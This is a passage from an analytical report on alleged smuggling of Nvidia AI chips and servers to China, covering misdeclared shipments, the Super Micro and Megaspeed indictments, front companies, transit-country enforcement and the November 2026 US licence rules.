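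On the day prosecutors announced the case, President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200 to China. His decision doesn't undo the charges, because the defendants had no licence for the exports at the time. H200 exports to China still need a licence, so a false declaration made to avoid applying for one would still be a crime.

#### Whether the HS code was false

Neither complaint quotes an HS code. O'Neill and Fox both write that the export papers "misclassified" the goods, but their examples are descriptions such as "adapters".

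The HS code may have been correct. US customs rulings and the Atlas Power judgment suggest that a baseboard belongs under the heading for computer parts, and the Justice Department says the conspirators passed the goods off as "generic computer parts". If the filer used that heading, the false statements were the description and the claim that no licence was needed. A later shipment was described as "contactor controllers", which would probably fall under a different heading because a contactor is a heavy-duty electrical switch.

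If the allegations are true, Gatekeeper meets the definition of HS code laundering because it involved false descriptions. The case is weaker evidence that smugglers choose false HS codes.

### Three hard cases

An exporter who declares a server to customs under the correct HS code but names a false end user is committing misdeclaration, but not HS code laundering. In the Super Micro case, the Department of Justice alleges that the defendants and a buyer in Southeast Asia prepared records falsely showing the buyer as the end user of servers that went on to China. The alleged offence doesn't depend on a wrong code, and an officer who checked only the classification would not detect a false end user.

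A vague but accurate description is harder to classify. "Computer parts" is true of an H100 baseboard, but also of many other products. If the HS code is also right, nobody has declared the goods as something else, so the definition doesn't apply. The exporter may still have committed an offence. Under the filing rules, the description should use the control list's terms, and the law on export information covers knowingly misleading statements as well as false ones. A court would probably look at the rest of the filing. A vague description could be careless if the filing gives the correct ECCN, but it would be much harder to explain if the filing says "No License Required".

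A freight forwarder who copies a customer's wrong code makes a false declaration but may not know it. In that case, the customer is using the forwarder to disguise the goods. If the forwarder noticed that something was wrong and avoided asking, that can count as knowledge. In Gatekeeper, the shipping company's employees told agents that someone in Hong Kong had directed the "adapter" shipments. Neither complaint accuses the company of knowing what was in the boxes.

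### Inconsistencies that expose a false declaration

A person who gives goods a false name also has to make the other records match it. Fox describes a later shipment of 85 A100 chips in which the other records did not match the false name.

Agents learned of the chips from an employee of Yuan's company and followed the pallet from the company's office in Virginia to a warehouse in New Jersey. The warehouse staff said they handled only imports, but the pallet was waiting for export. Its labels read "contactor controllers" and its packing slip named a company in Germany. After the agents' visit, the destination changed to Taiwan. The new invoice listed the goods as "PCIe modules" (computer components), but the shipment's commodity description was still "contactor controllers". The original packing list had the same Colorado address as the "adapter" shipments to Canada. Agents had visited that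 address and found a co-working space where nobody had heard of the company. When agents opened the 26 boxes on 10 June, they found the chips.

Price can expose a false description too. Fox values the 85 chips at about $663,000, or $7,800 each, and the baseboards in Hsu's second order cost about $185,000 each. Either price would be suspiciously high for an adapter. If the exporter declares a low value to match the description, that value will conflict with the supplier's invoice and the bank transfers. Investigators can obtain those records, but a customs officer at the airport may not have them.

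Weight could help to distinguish a box of chips from a box of wood pulp, but it is little help in telling similar circuit boards apart. An unfamiliar brand is also weak evidence by itself, since new electronics brands appear all the time. SANDKYAN was more suspicious because its labels were being put over Nvidia's. The stated origin was also inconsistent, as one message in the group chat specified "Made in China", but the boxes in the warehouse were marked "Made in Taiwan".

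Most of these discrepancies could have innocent explanations, since small exporters do use co-working spaces, for example, but several together are harder to explain. In Gatekeeper, they seem to have helped agents build the case more than start it. The "adapter" filings continued for two months, and according to the complaints, agents examined them after someone told them about the warehouse. The Atlanta seizure may have been different, but the public accounts don't explain why agents stopped that shipment.

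### How often prosecutors allege a false description

*Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) compares four federal cases filed between November 2025 and October 2026. Prosecutors allege a false buyer, end user or destination in each case, but Dennis reports a false description of the goods only in Gatekeeper.

| Case | Alleged falsehood about recipient or destination | Alleged falsehood about the goods |
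|---|---|---|
| Gatekeeper, Houston | False end users and customers | "Adapters" and similar descriptions |
| Tampa | Fake contracts and a front company | None reported |
| Super Micro | False end user | None reported, though the boxes were unmarked |
| Los Angeles | Papers naming Malaysia or Singapore | None reported |

In the newest case, in Los Angeles, prosecutors announced a three-count indictment over servers allegedly smuggled to China (Department of Justice, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer*, 2026). News reports and press releases can leave out details of an indictment, so the share of cases with false descriptions is at least one in four.

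Four cases are too few to estimate how common each practice is, and they are not a random sample, because prosecutors can charge only what investigators have found and can prove. Smugglers who use a false end user often have to get past a seller's compliance staff, which leaves emails and certificates behind. When a false description works, the filing appears to cover an ordinary product, so nobody has a reason to examine it. Charged cases therefore probably understate the share of smuggling that relies on false descriptions, though no one knows by how much.

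The licence rules also give a reason to expect false recipients to be more common in these cases. EconoTimes reports that exports to Malaysia and Singapore didn't need a licence when the Los Angeles shipments left, so an exporter who claimed that the servers would stay there could describe them truthfully. The November 2026 rule requires licences for both countries unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. Falsely naming either country as the destination will no longer be enough to avoid a licence, so customs officers may see more false descriptions, or more buyers falsely presented as American.

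## Transshipment, re-export and diversion

Export papers that name Malaysia as a server's destination are false if the exporter already plans to send the server on to China. They are accurate if it stays in Malaysia. The first flight is the same in both cases, so separate terms for a route and a violation are useful.

Transshipment, which is lawful in itself, means moving goods through a third country on the way to their destination. Re-export means sending goods from the foreign country that first received them to another foreign country, and it may need a licence. Diversion means sending controlled goods to a destination, user or use that the law or the licence does not allow.

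### One server, four journeys

Suppose a builder in California sells an AI server to a university in Norway.

| What happens | Transshipment? | Re-export? | Diversion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The server changes planes in Germany and goes on to the university | Yes | No | No |
| The university later makes a lawful sale to a hospital in Sweden, and a lorry takes the server straight there | No | Yes | No |
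| The university sells the server, without a licence, to a Norwegian subsidiary of a company headquartered in China | No | No | Yes |
| A broker names the university as the end user but sends the server through Norway to China without a licence | Yes, if China was the plan from the start | Yes, if someone decided on China later | Yes |

Selling a server without a licence to a subsidiary of a company headquartered in China is diversion even if the server stays where it was delivered, because the licence requirement for these companies applies wherever they take delivery.

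The broker's shipment is harder to label. US rules treat goods that only pass through a country as an export to their final destination. If the broker always meant the server for China, the shipment is an export from California to China with a stop in Norway. If the university really bought the server and a later owner sent it to China, that later shipment is a re-export from Norway. The boxes and flights could be identical in both cases, so the label depends on what people planned when the server left California.

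Both versions need a licence, so prosecutors can often allege the two together. The plan still matters for the export declaration. A filer who enters Norway as the ultimate destination makes a false statement if they know the server is bound for China, but not if they honestly believe the Norwegian sale is genuine, even if a later owner re-exports the server to China.

### Rerouting to avoid tariffs

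Trade officials also use "transshipment" for a way to evade import duties, the subject of a White House report in August 2026. In a typical case, a manufacturer in China sends furniture to Vietnam, relabels it as Vietnamese and ships it to the United States to pay a lower tariff.

Furniture importers and chip exporters may use many of the same ports and forwarders, but the furniture is entering the United States and the chips are leaving it. The furniture importer lies about where the goods came from to avoid duty, while the chip exporter lies about where the chips are going or who will have them to evade a licence requirement. An importer who paid the right duty could bring in as much furniture as it liked, but paying a tax does not allow an exporter to ship an H100 to Shanghai without a licence.

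If a Vietnamese factory turns imported parts into a substantially different product, US customs generally accepts the product as Vietnamese. But a controlled chip put into a server in Malaysia normally remains subject to US export controls.

Someone who flies a foreign-made H200 straight from Taiwan to China without a licence breaks US export rules but owes no US tariff, because the chip never enters the United States. Figures on tariff evasion through Southeast Asia therefore can't be used to estimate how many chips are reaching China.

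### The Super Micro indictment of March 2026

The largest of the US prosecutions by value concerns servers made by Super Micro, a California company that builds machines around Nvidia's chips. On 19 March 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed charges against three people. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder, board member and senior vice president of the company. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang managed sales in its Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Sun has since pleaded guilty and Liaw has pleaded not guilty, so the account below is mostly allegations that have not been tested at trial.

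The alleged scheme depended on a company in Southeast Asia that prosecutors call Company-1. According to *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They had executives at Company-1 order servers as if for the company's own use. The servers, often assembled in the United States, went to Super Micro's facilities in Taiwan and then to Company-1 in Southeast Asia. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China, although nobody had a licence to send them there.

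The sale was nominally to a customer in Southeast Asia. If the allegations are true, the servers were destined for China before they left the factory, and Taiwan and Company-1's warehouses were stops on the way. That would make the sale both transshipment and diversion, like the broker's shipment through Norway.

China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026) dates the start of the scheme to around October 2023, the month BIS announced its second round of chip controls. According to the prosecutors' announcement, Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and at least $510 million worth of US-assembled servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. News reports often give the larger figure as the value of the diverted servers. The true value could be anywhere between the two, and prosecutors clearly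 believe it is well above the lower one.

About a fifth of two years' purchases went to China within a few weeks. Exporters at the time expected the AI Diffusion Rule's new licence requirements to begin on 15 May 2025, which may explain the rush.

#### The company's own checks

As Company-1's orders grew, Super Micro's compliance staff put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Prosecutors also accuse Chang of managing the auditors' access, arranging for a "friendly" auditor and helping to produce false leases for data-centre space.

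The leases mattered because this many servers need a great deal of electricity. A server with eight advanced chips costs very roughly $300,000 and draws about 10 kilowatts. At that price, $2.5 billion buys more than 8,000 servers, which would together draw over 80 megawatts. A customer without a large data centre could not plausibly be the end user, and an auditor could work this out without inspecting the hardware.

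When Super Micro audited Company-1 in August 2025, the real servers had allegedly gone to China and the defendants had set out thousands of non-working "dummy" replicas in their place. The Commerce Department planned its own end-use check (an official visit or inquiry to confirm who has the goods and what they are used for) for that December. Prosecutors allege that Sun and another broker prepared some of the same replicas for this check, and that surveillance cameras recorded them moving labels and serial-number stickers between boxes and machines.

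Prosecutors describe this as an attempt to pass the inspection but don't say whether it worked. They filed the indictment about three months later. Serial number labels were evidently weak proof that a working server was present, although counting labelled machines is a natural way to audit a warehouse.

#### Sun's guilty plea

On 8 October 2026, Sun pleaded guilty to four conspiracy counts. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) lists them as violating export controls, smuggling, defrauding the United States and obstructing justice. The March indictment had only the first three.

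Sun's guilty plea makes it much harder to argue that no diversion took place, but it doesn't prove that Liaw took part, because a plea binds only the person who enters it. Liaw's lawyers could accept that Sun ran a smuggling operation and still dispute what their client knew.

### The superseding indictment of December 2026

On 8 December 2026, prosecutors unsealed a superseding indictment, which replaces the earlier charges in the case. It adds Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese businessman, and for the first time officially links the case to Megaspeed, a cloud-computing company in Singapore.

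Shao allegedly paid for Nvidia-equipped servers for Megaspeed and its customers and coordinated the servers' shipment to China. In the Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026), Attorney General Todd Blanche says Shao used his own companies "as a front" to hide who the orders were for. One of those companies develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). Prosecutors also allege that some of Megaspeed's customers have ties to the Chinese military.

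Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026) gives a more detailed chronology. Inquisitr uses AI tools to produce its stories, so the details warrant some caution, but the article draws on the charges and Associated Press reporting. In late February 2025, Super Micro put a compliance hold on Megaspeed. Sun allegedly told Liaw that Megaspeed couldn't become a customer because it could not pass Super Micro's checks. Liaw then asked Sun to order more than 1,000 servers through a Japanese company, and wrote in a text message that Megaspeed was the real buyer.

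Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list in June 2025. The next month, Liaw allegedly told Shao that Super Micro was starting to take orders for Nvidia-equipped servers and urged him to order 256 quickly.

If the messages are genuine and complete, they are stronger evidence of knowledge than anything in the public record on Company-1. An executive who deals with a firm in Southeast Asia can say he believed its papers, but he would find it harder to explain a request to put an order in another company's name after his own compliance staff had rejected the buyer. Liaw's lawyers declined to comment to Reuters.

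Megaspeed and Company-1 are probably different firms, because Company-1 was still receiving hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of servers in April and May 2025, two months after the hold on Megaspeed. Prosecutors now seem to describe at least two channels that ran through the same Super Micro executives.

All three defendants are charged with conspiring to violate export controls, to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States. Liaw is awaiting trial before Judge Edgardo Ramos. Chang and Shao are fugitives.

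### Megaspeed

Prosecutors have not charged Megaspeed. In November 2026 the company said that it conducts "legitimate and lawful business" and has procedures for complying with US export controls. It has also said it is investigating internally. US authorities had been investigating the company since 2024, according to The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S'pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026), which carries a Reuters report on the charges.

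Journalists have put Megaspeed's imports of Nvidia hardware at $4.6 billion. Most or all of those purchases could be lawful. A cloud company needs many servers, and it can serve customers in China without sending any servers there, because the customers can use them over the internet. US rules generally allowed such remote access until BIS restricted it in November 2026. Prosecutors now allege physical shipment to China, which needed a licence both before and after that change.

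Megaspeed's ownership has long been in dispute. The company split off from a Chinese games business in 2023. Nvidia has said that Megaspeed has no Chinese shareholders, while US officials have looked into whether people in China control it. The new indictment mentions an "Owner-1", and a person familiar with the matter told Reuters that this is Alice Huang, who led Megaspeed until 2025. US officials have accused her of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. The indictment does not name her or accuse her of a crime.

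The location of Megaspeed's parent company could matter as much as the location of the servers, because the licence requirement also depends on where a buyer's parent has its headquarters. An owner's nationality alone would not settle whether the deliveries were violations. If the parent were headquartered in China, unlicensed deliveries could have been violations even if every server were still running in Southeast Asia. If it were headquartered elsewhere, prosecutors would need to show that someone moved servers on or planned to.

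### Other US prosecutions

Besides the Super Micro case and Operation Gatekeeper, US prosecutors have brought at least four cases over AI chips or servers allegedly bound for China.

| Case | Goods and value | Alleged route and deception | Charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, California | Nvidia chips worth tens of millions of dollars | Through Singapore and Malaysia, with customers there named as the recipients | Criminal complaint, August 2025 |
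| Janford Realtor, Florida | 400 A100 chips exported, and further shipments of H100s and H200s stopped; about $3.9 million in payments from China | Through Malaysia and Thailand, with fake contracts and a front company | Indictment of four people, November 2025 |
| Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English | Chips worth millions of dollars | To China through Thailand | Conspiracy charges, March 2026 |
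| Greg Lui, owner of Earthmade Computer, California | Servers worth more than $300 million | Through third countries, with papers naming Malaysia or Singapore | Three-count indictment; arrest on 1 October 2026 |

Some of these cases may have moved beyond the charges in the table.

Public records describe how investigators found some schemes in more detail than others. In the Geng and Yang case, a US export control officer in Singapore looked for a customer named on an invoice for about $28 million and could not find the company at its stated address. The firms in Singapore and Malaysia that supposedly received the goods also did not appear to be paying for them, while money arrived from Hong Kong and mainland China. Agents later searched the defendants' office and found messages on their phones about shipping chips to China through Malaysia.

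The evidence against the people behind Janford Realtor also includes money from China. Agents stopped two of their four planned exports. In Lui's case, the FBI credited its own investigation and thanked partners in government and the private sector, so a company may have helped. The Department of Justice quotes an FBI official who says Lui allegedly sold the servers to the Chinese government, a more direct accusation about the buyer than in most chip cases.

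In the Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*, prosecutors allege that Zheng, Kelly and English tried to buy chips from a California hardware company. Conspiracy charges do not require that any chips reached China, so adding up the values in these cases would not give the amount diverted. The total would mix completed exports, stopped shipments, purchases and orders that may never have gone through.

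### Front companies

A front company buys or receives goods in its own name to hide the real buyer. A distributor that is open about reselling is not a front, even though it also buys in its own name. An agent that tells the seller whom it represents is not a front either. A shell company, which has no real operations, becomes a front only when someone uses it to hide a buyer.

Janford Realtor fits the popular idea of a front company. Despite its name, it never took part in a property deal, according to prosecutors. Its interest in data-centre chips would have been an obvious red flag to any seller who asked why an estate agent wanted them.

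At least one of Shao's alleged fronts was a working electronics business, so checking for an office, employees and a history would not have exposed it. The Japanese company in Liaw's alleged messages could also have been a genuine business, and it is unclear whether it knew whom it was buying for. Such checks would catch an empty shell like Janford but could miss a real firm that places someone else's order under its own name.

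The most useful evidence about a front company is often whether its purchases make sense for its business. This evidence concerns the buyer's capacity or money, which customs codes don't record. Company-1 allegedly needed false leases because it had bought more servers than it could plausibly run. Geng and Yang's supposed customers did not seem to be paying for their chips. In Gatekeeper, a Hong Kong firm paid the deposit on an order supposedly meant for Thailand.

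### False end users and the first sale

A front company usually also needs a false end-user statement, since a seller who knows the buyer's name will ask what the goods are for. The statement has to deceive the seller before it deceives any government, which is one reason private compliance staff appear so often in these cases. In the Super Micro case, they asked for leases, put orders on hold and inspected warehouses before the government carried out its own inspection.

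The schemes also tend to start with a sale that looks lawful. Nvidia sold chips to Super Micro, an established server builder, and in Gatekeeper the seller was Lenovo. Super Micro's sales to Company-1 are harder to classify. They would have been lawful if Company-1 had been the end user and Super Micro had known nothing to the contrary. If Liaw and Chang knew the servers were going to China, the sales were part of the violation from the start, even though the company's paperwork looked the same.

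In most of these prosecutions, the alleged plan to smuggle the chips preceded their purchase, so it is too simple to say that they were sold lawfully and smuggled later. Evidence of the plan was available at the time of sale, at least in principle, in the buyer's payments, premises or messages. In a real resale, the first buyer wants the chips and someone decides to break the law only afterwards, so the seller has little to find when the sale is made.

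A ban on selling to named companies does not solve this problem by itself. Super Micro's hold and Nvidia's no-sell list both stopped orders in Megaspeed's name, but prosecutors allege that Liaw and Shao responded by using another name.

### What Nvidia and Super Micro say

Prosecutors have not accused Nvidia or its chief executive, Jensen Huang, of taking part in the alleged scheme, and the company says it is cooperating with the government. Huang told a Senate committee in early December 2026 that diversion was hard to control because it probably came from Nvidia's "customer's customer's customer" (Oreskovic, 2026, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*).

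Nvidia sold to Super Micro, which sold to Company-1, and the buyers in China came later in the chain. Nvidia had no contract with Company-1 in that chain and may never have seen its documents.

Nvidia put Megaspeed on a no-sell list because, Fortune reported, the company would not open some boxes. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, nevertheless told senators that Nvidia had found no evidence of diversion by Megaspeed. The charges came days later. Huang's statement is compatible with the charges, since prosecutors can obtain private messages that a supplier cannot, but the case suggests that a supplier's failure to find diversion is weak evidence that none occurred.

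Huang has also acknowledged an affair with Alice Huang (no relation), which he continued after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. The affair is a reason for someone independent to check Nvidia's conclusions about Megaspeed, but it isn't evidence that he helped anyone smuggle chips. Blanche has said the Justice Department has no evidence that he broke the law. Nvidia has delayed its quarterly financial report while it examines possible export-control violations and reviews its disclosures.

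Super Micro presents itself as a victim. It pointed out in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) that it was not a defendant, and it still isn't. In December it blamed "three rogue individuals" for getting around its controls, and said it had blocked business with Megaspeed since February 2025. Liaw has left the board, and the independent directors have hired a law firm and a consultancy to help investigate the alleged conduct and the company's trade compliance.

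The charges partly support this account. Prosecutors describe Super Micro's compliance staff as deceived by the defendants, and there would have been no need to build thousands of replicas to fool the auditor if the auditor had been in on the scheme. But Liaw was a co-founder and director, and the holds on Company-1 did not stop it from buying $2.5 billion worth of servers. Under BIS's rules, an employee's knowledge can count as the company's, so Super Micro could face a civil penalty even if its whole compliance team acted honestly.

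## Whose law applies in a transit country

If the charges in the Super Micro case are true, the last customs officers who could have stopped the servers on their way to China worked for an Asian government. Customs officers enforce the law of the country that employs them, and a server that needs a US licence to go to China may need no permit under that law. The officers would then have no legal ground to hold it.

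### How far US law reaches

The United States says its export controls apply to the goods wherever they go. International law gives states fairly wide freedom to make rules about conduct abroad, but much less to enforce them there. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission. So the United States can declare that a sale between two Malaysian companies needs a US licence, but it can't send agents into a Malaysian warehouse to stop the sale without Malaysia's permission.

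The US claim to jurisdiction is most contentious when the goods, the seller and the buyer are all foreign. The "foreign direct product" rule covers advanced chips made abroad with US technology, and Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 rule keeps that rule's worldwide scope.

Big companies usually comply with US export rules because they have a lot to lose by defying the US government. In June 2026, BIS announced that Bosch, a German company that had reported itself, would pay a penalty of about $36 million for supplying Huawei with some $72 million worth of foreign-produced sensors and car software without a licence. A small reseller with no American assets may have little to lose. BIS can put the reseller on the Entity List, which makes future purchases harder but doesn't recover any chips.

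A visit to Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company in the latest Super Micro indictment, shows the difference between making rules and enforcing them. On 24 June 2025, BIS officers checked on goods the company had already received, which the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) describes as a voluntary check. The same day, local police interviewed Alice Huang, then Megaspeed's chief executive, and impounded her passport under Singapore's criminal procedure code.

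### Four jurisdictions compared

Singapore, Malaysia, Taiwan and Hong Kong all have export controls that cover at least some goods in transit. Their control lists largely follow those of the multilateral regimes, in which supplier countries agree on common lists of sensitive goods. The US went beyond those lists when it added the performance thresholds in 3A090. It can therefore control a fast chip that Singapore does not list, although some servers may be listed there for another reason, such as encryption.

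| Jurisdiction | Main law | Approach to US unilateral controls | Action on AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Strategic Goods (Control) Act | Does not enforce them, but prosecutes fraud | Charges against five people and six companies |
| Malaysia | Strategic Trade Act 2010 | Has its own permit rule for US-origin AI chips | Seizures worth over 100 million ringgit |
| Taiwan | Foreign Trade Act | Applies its own list, which partly tracks US policy | Three arrests and 50 servers seized in May 2026 |
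| Hong Kong | Import and Export Ordinance | Does not enforce them | Seizure of misdeclared chips in 2023 |

#### Singapore

The Ministry of Home Affairs says that Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but that it expects companies to take them into account and will act against fraud.

Singapore's main case began in February 2025, when prosecutors charged three men with fraud by false representation. They allegedly lied about who would use servers bought from Dell, Super Micro and Asus, according to The Standard's *Singapore police say AI chip fraud suspects face additional fraud*. In April 2026 prosecutors charged a fourth person, the chief financial officer of Aperia International. Singapore Police Force's *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud* (2026) alleges that she conspired with two of the men to deceive Dell's Singapore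 branch between November 2023 and February 2025. By then, police had looked into 22 individuals and companies.

In July 2026 prosecutors added charges, some for money laundering, and charged four companies. By then the police had seized or frozen more than S$56 million in assets, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026).

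The latest charges came on 13 November 2026, against a fifth person and two more companies (Singapore Police Force's *Fifth Individual and Two Additional Companies Charged In Relation To The Case*, 2026). EconoTimes' *Singapore Charges Shi Bingzhe and Two Firms in 917-Server Case* (2026) reports that the two companies allegedly obtained 917 servers from Aperia in 41 transactions.

Fraud law lets Singapore act without enforcing American rules. The alleged victim is the supplier, and prosecutors don't have to show that anyone needed a US licence. The maximum sentence is 20 years, the same as under the main US export control law. But a buyer who told the truth and later decided to divert the servers may not have defrauded the supplier, and a fraud charge is harder to prove if the supplier's own managers knew where the servers were going.

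Prosecutors also have to prove that the stated end user was false, and the evidence may be abroad. In the Megaspeed investigation, the servers passed through Singapore to Malaysia without entering the Singapore market. The police needed records from other countries to find out whether the servers went on from Malaysia. They asked US authorities in July 2025 for help getting Super Micro to cooperate, and repeated the request several times from September. The ministry says it has received "limited information or assistance".

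In February 2026, the police concluded that they had too little evidence that Huang had committed an offence over the declarations. They gave her a stern warning for providing inaccurate information about her role and barred her from returning to Singapore. Their investigation of Megaspeed and six other people continues, but none of the six has been in the country since it began.

According to the US account in The Business Times' *US agents, Singapore officials conducted Megaspeed check in June 2025* (2026), the Commerce Department opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024. Singapore says it first learned of US interest in the company at the June 2025 check, four months after starting its own inquiry. If both accounts are right, the two governments spent those four months investigating the same company separately. Earlier contact might have helped, but the public record doesn't show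 whether it would have produced enough evidence for a charge.

#### Malaysia

Malaysia has come closest to addressing the US concern in its own law. In July 2025 it began requiring a permit for US-origin AI chips that leave the country, including chips in transit. The government used a provision of the Strategic Trade Act that covers unlisted goods, so it didn't have to wait for a change to the control list.

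Malaysia's permit covers only chips leaving the country. Malaysia requires no licence to import AI chips and does not make data centres disclose their end users, according to *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026). Without import and end-user records, officials have a harder time noticing that chips have gone missing from a data centre.

On 15 October 2026, customs officers inspected a shipment in the free trade zone of Kuala Lumpur's main airport and found 30 servers containing advanced AI chips, worth about 49.5 million ringgit (S$15.5 million). AsiaOne's *AI chips worth $15.5m seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says* (2026) reports that the servers had come from one Asian country and were bound for another. The airport's customs director said the shipper had falsely declared them as electronic components. Customs suspects that the network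 behind a similar attempt in June was also responsible for this shipment, and has linked at least five cases to that network.

If the allegation is true, this was probably HS code laundering, as alleged in Operation Gatekeeper. Without the permit requirement, Malaysian officers could still have acted on a false declaration, but an exporter who described the servers honestly might have broken no Malaysian law.

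The five cases together involve chips worth more than 100 million ringgit (about S$31 million), a small fraction of the $510 million worth of servers that allegedly reached China through Company-1 in a few weeks of 2025. The seizures show that the permit rule can work, but they are little help in estimating how much gets through.

Malaysia has been less consistent about Megaspeed. On 10 November 2026, the trade minister said that Speedmatrix, the company's Malaysian arm, was not under investigation because there was no credible evidence or formal foreign request. Three days later, his ministry said it was checking with customs whether chips brought into Malaysia had left again, and denied that it had cleared anyone. By 19 November, a deputy minister had told parliament that customs and other enforcement agencies would help with a review (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip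 shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*).

#### Taiwan

Taiwan requires permits for what it calls strategic high-tech commodities. In June 2025 it added Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC to its list of restricted parties, so Taiwanese exporters now need their own government's permission to supply two companies that the United States had already restricted. Because Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips and regards China as a military threat, it has reasons to stop diversion that Singapore and Malaysia largely lack.

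In May 2026, Taiwanese authorities seized 50 Super Micro servers and arrested three people suspected of smuggling them to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro says it assisted Taiwanese authorities in server smuggling bust*. RTTNews' *Supermicro To Cooperate With Officials To Prevent Illicit Diversion Of Server Technology* reports that Super Micro had sold the servers to an authorised reseller and that the suspects acquired them afterwards.

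The investigation later reached some of Super Micro's employees. The company put them on leave and gave investigators access to their computers, but denied reports of a raid on its Taipei office (Tom's Hardware, *Supermicro denies that its offices were raided by Taiwanese authorities*). In its *Taiwan Business Update* (2026), Super Micro said the authorities had confirmed that the company was not a target.

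#### Hong Kong

Hong Kong licenses trade in strategic goods and enforces United Nations sanctions, but its government says it has no authority to enforce sanctions that other countries impose on their own. The United States has treated Hong Kong as part of China for export control purposes since 2020. US rules for China therefore apply to an AI chip bound for Hong Kong, and naming Hong Kong as the destination gives the exporter no legal advantage.

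Once an unlicensed chip has arrived in Hong Kong, US law can do little to keep it from reaching the neighbouring mainland. Hong Kong officers have no duty to ask for a BIS licence. Misdeclaration is still an offence there, as the 2023 seizure of integrated circuits declared as wood pulp showed, but officers would have much less reason to act if the declaration were accurate.

### The five-country rule of November 2026

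Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a US licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The requirement also covers re-exports to these countries and transfers within them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) says they present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The commerce secretary can add countries to the list, and the bureau is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

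The rule partly avoids the problem of jurisdiction. Previously, a seller could generally send chips to a genuine Malaysian buyer without applying to BIS, and the US government then depended on others to notice if the chips were shipped on to another country. Now BIS can question the buyer's account before the chips leave. It will still rely heavily on what buyers and sellers write in the application, and the Super Micro case suggests that people will forge leases to support false claims.

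Companies headquartered in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, can receive chips in the five countries without this licence if the exporter meets reporting requirements. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, describes this as a two-tier system, with strict licensing for local operators and an exemption for Amazon, Microsoft and Google. According to The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026), analysts believe some corporate customers may turn to the American firms for more certain access to the latest chips.

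Nationality is a rough guide to risk. The US government can probably hold Microsoft to account more easily than a new reseller in Johor, but a Singaporean university now faces more paperwork than an American tenant next door, even when the university is more careful.

In the rule, BIS also warns governments that it will monitor for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips, or a lower status in the US export control system. It may also put foreign companies and individuals on the Entity List or temporarily ban exports to them. "Tolerate" could be read broadly. Singapore, for example, openly declines to enforce US export controls but is prosecuting people who allegedly lied to get servers, and it is up to Washington to decide whether that counts as tolerating evasion.

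On 23 November, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved to add Megaspeed and six related companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. A listing doesn't require a conviction or the consent of any of those governments.

### The exception for the United Arab Emirates

In July 2026, four months before the five-country rule, BIS had instead eased export controls for the United Arab Emirates (UAE), another major trading hub. It moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, which gives the government and approved companies licence-free access to a range of controlled goods. It also approved the UAE government and certain companies to receive AI chips and servers without a licence.

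BIS cited the UAE's military partnership with the United States and its "commitment to preventing the diversion and misuse of sensitive U.S. technology". The UAE had also reaffirmed a promise to match its investments at home with investments in US computing infrastructure. In its announcement, BIS didn't compare the risk of diversion in the UAE with the risk in Singapore or Malaysia, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference in treatment comes from better safeguards and how much from the military partnership and the investments.

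Both policies exempt recipients that Washington trusts. BIS approves these recipients in the UAE, while those in the five countries qualify by having an American headquarters. Singapore appears to want terms closer to the UAE's. Ng (2026) reports in *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses* that Singapore's digital development minister, Josephine Teo, is asking for trusted access.

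### Export-control clauses in trade agreements

The United States has also used trade negotiations to bring other countries' controls closer to its own. It signed a reciprocal trade agreement with Malaysia in October 2025. The agreement's section on economic and national security commits Malaysia, in broad terms, to cooperate on trade in sensitive technology, align with US unilateral export controls, and keep its companies from undermining them. Cambodia signed a similar agreement the same day.

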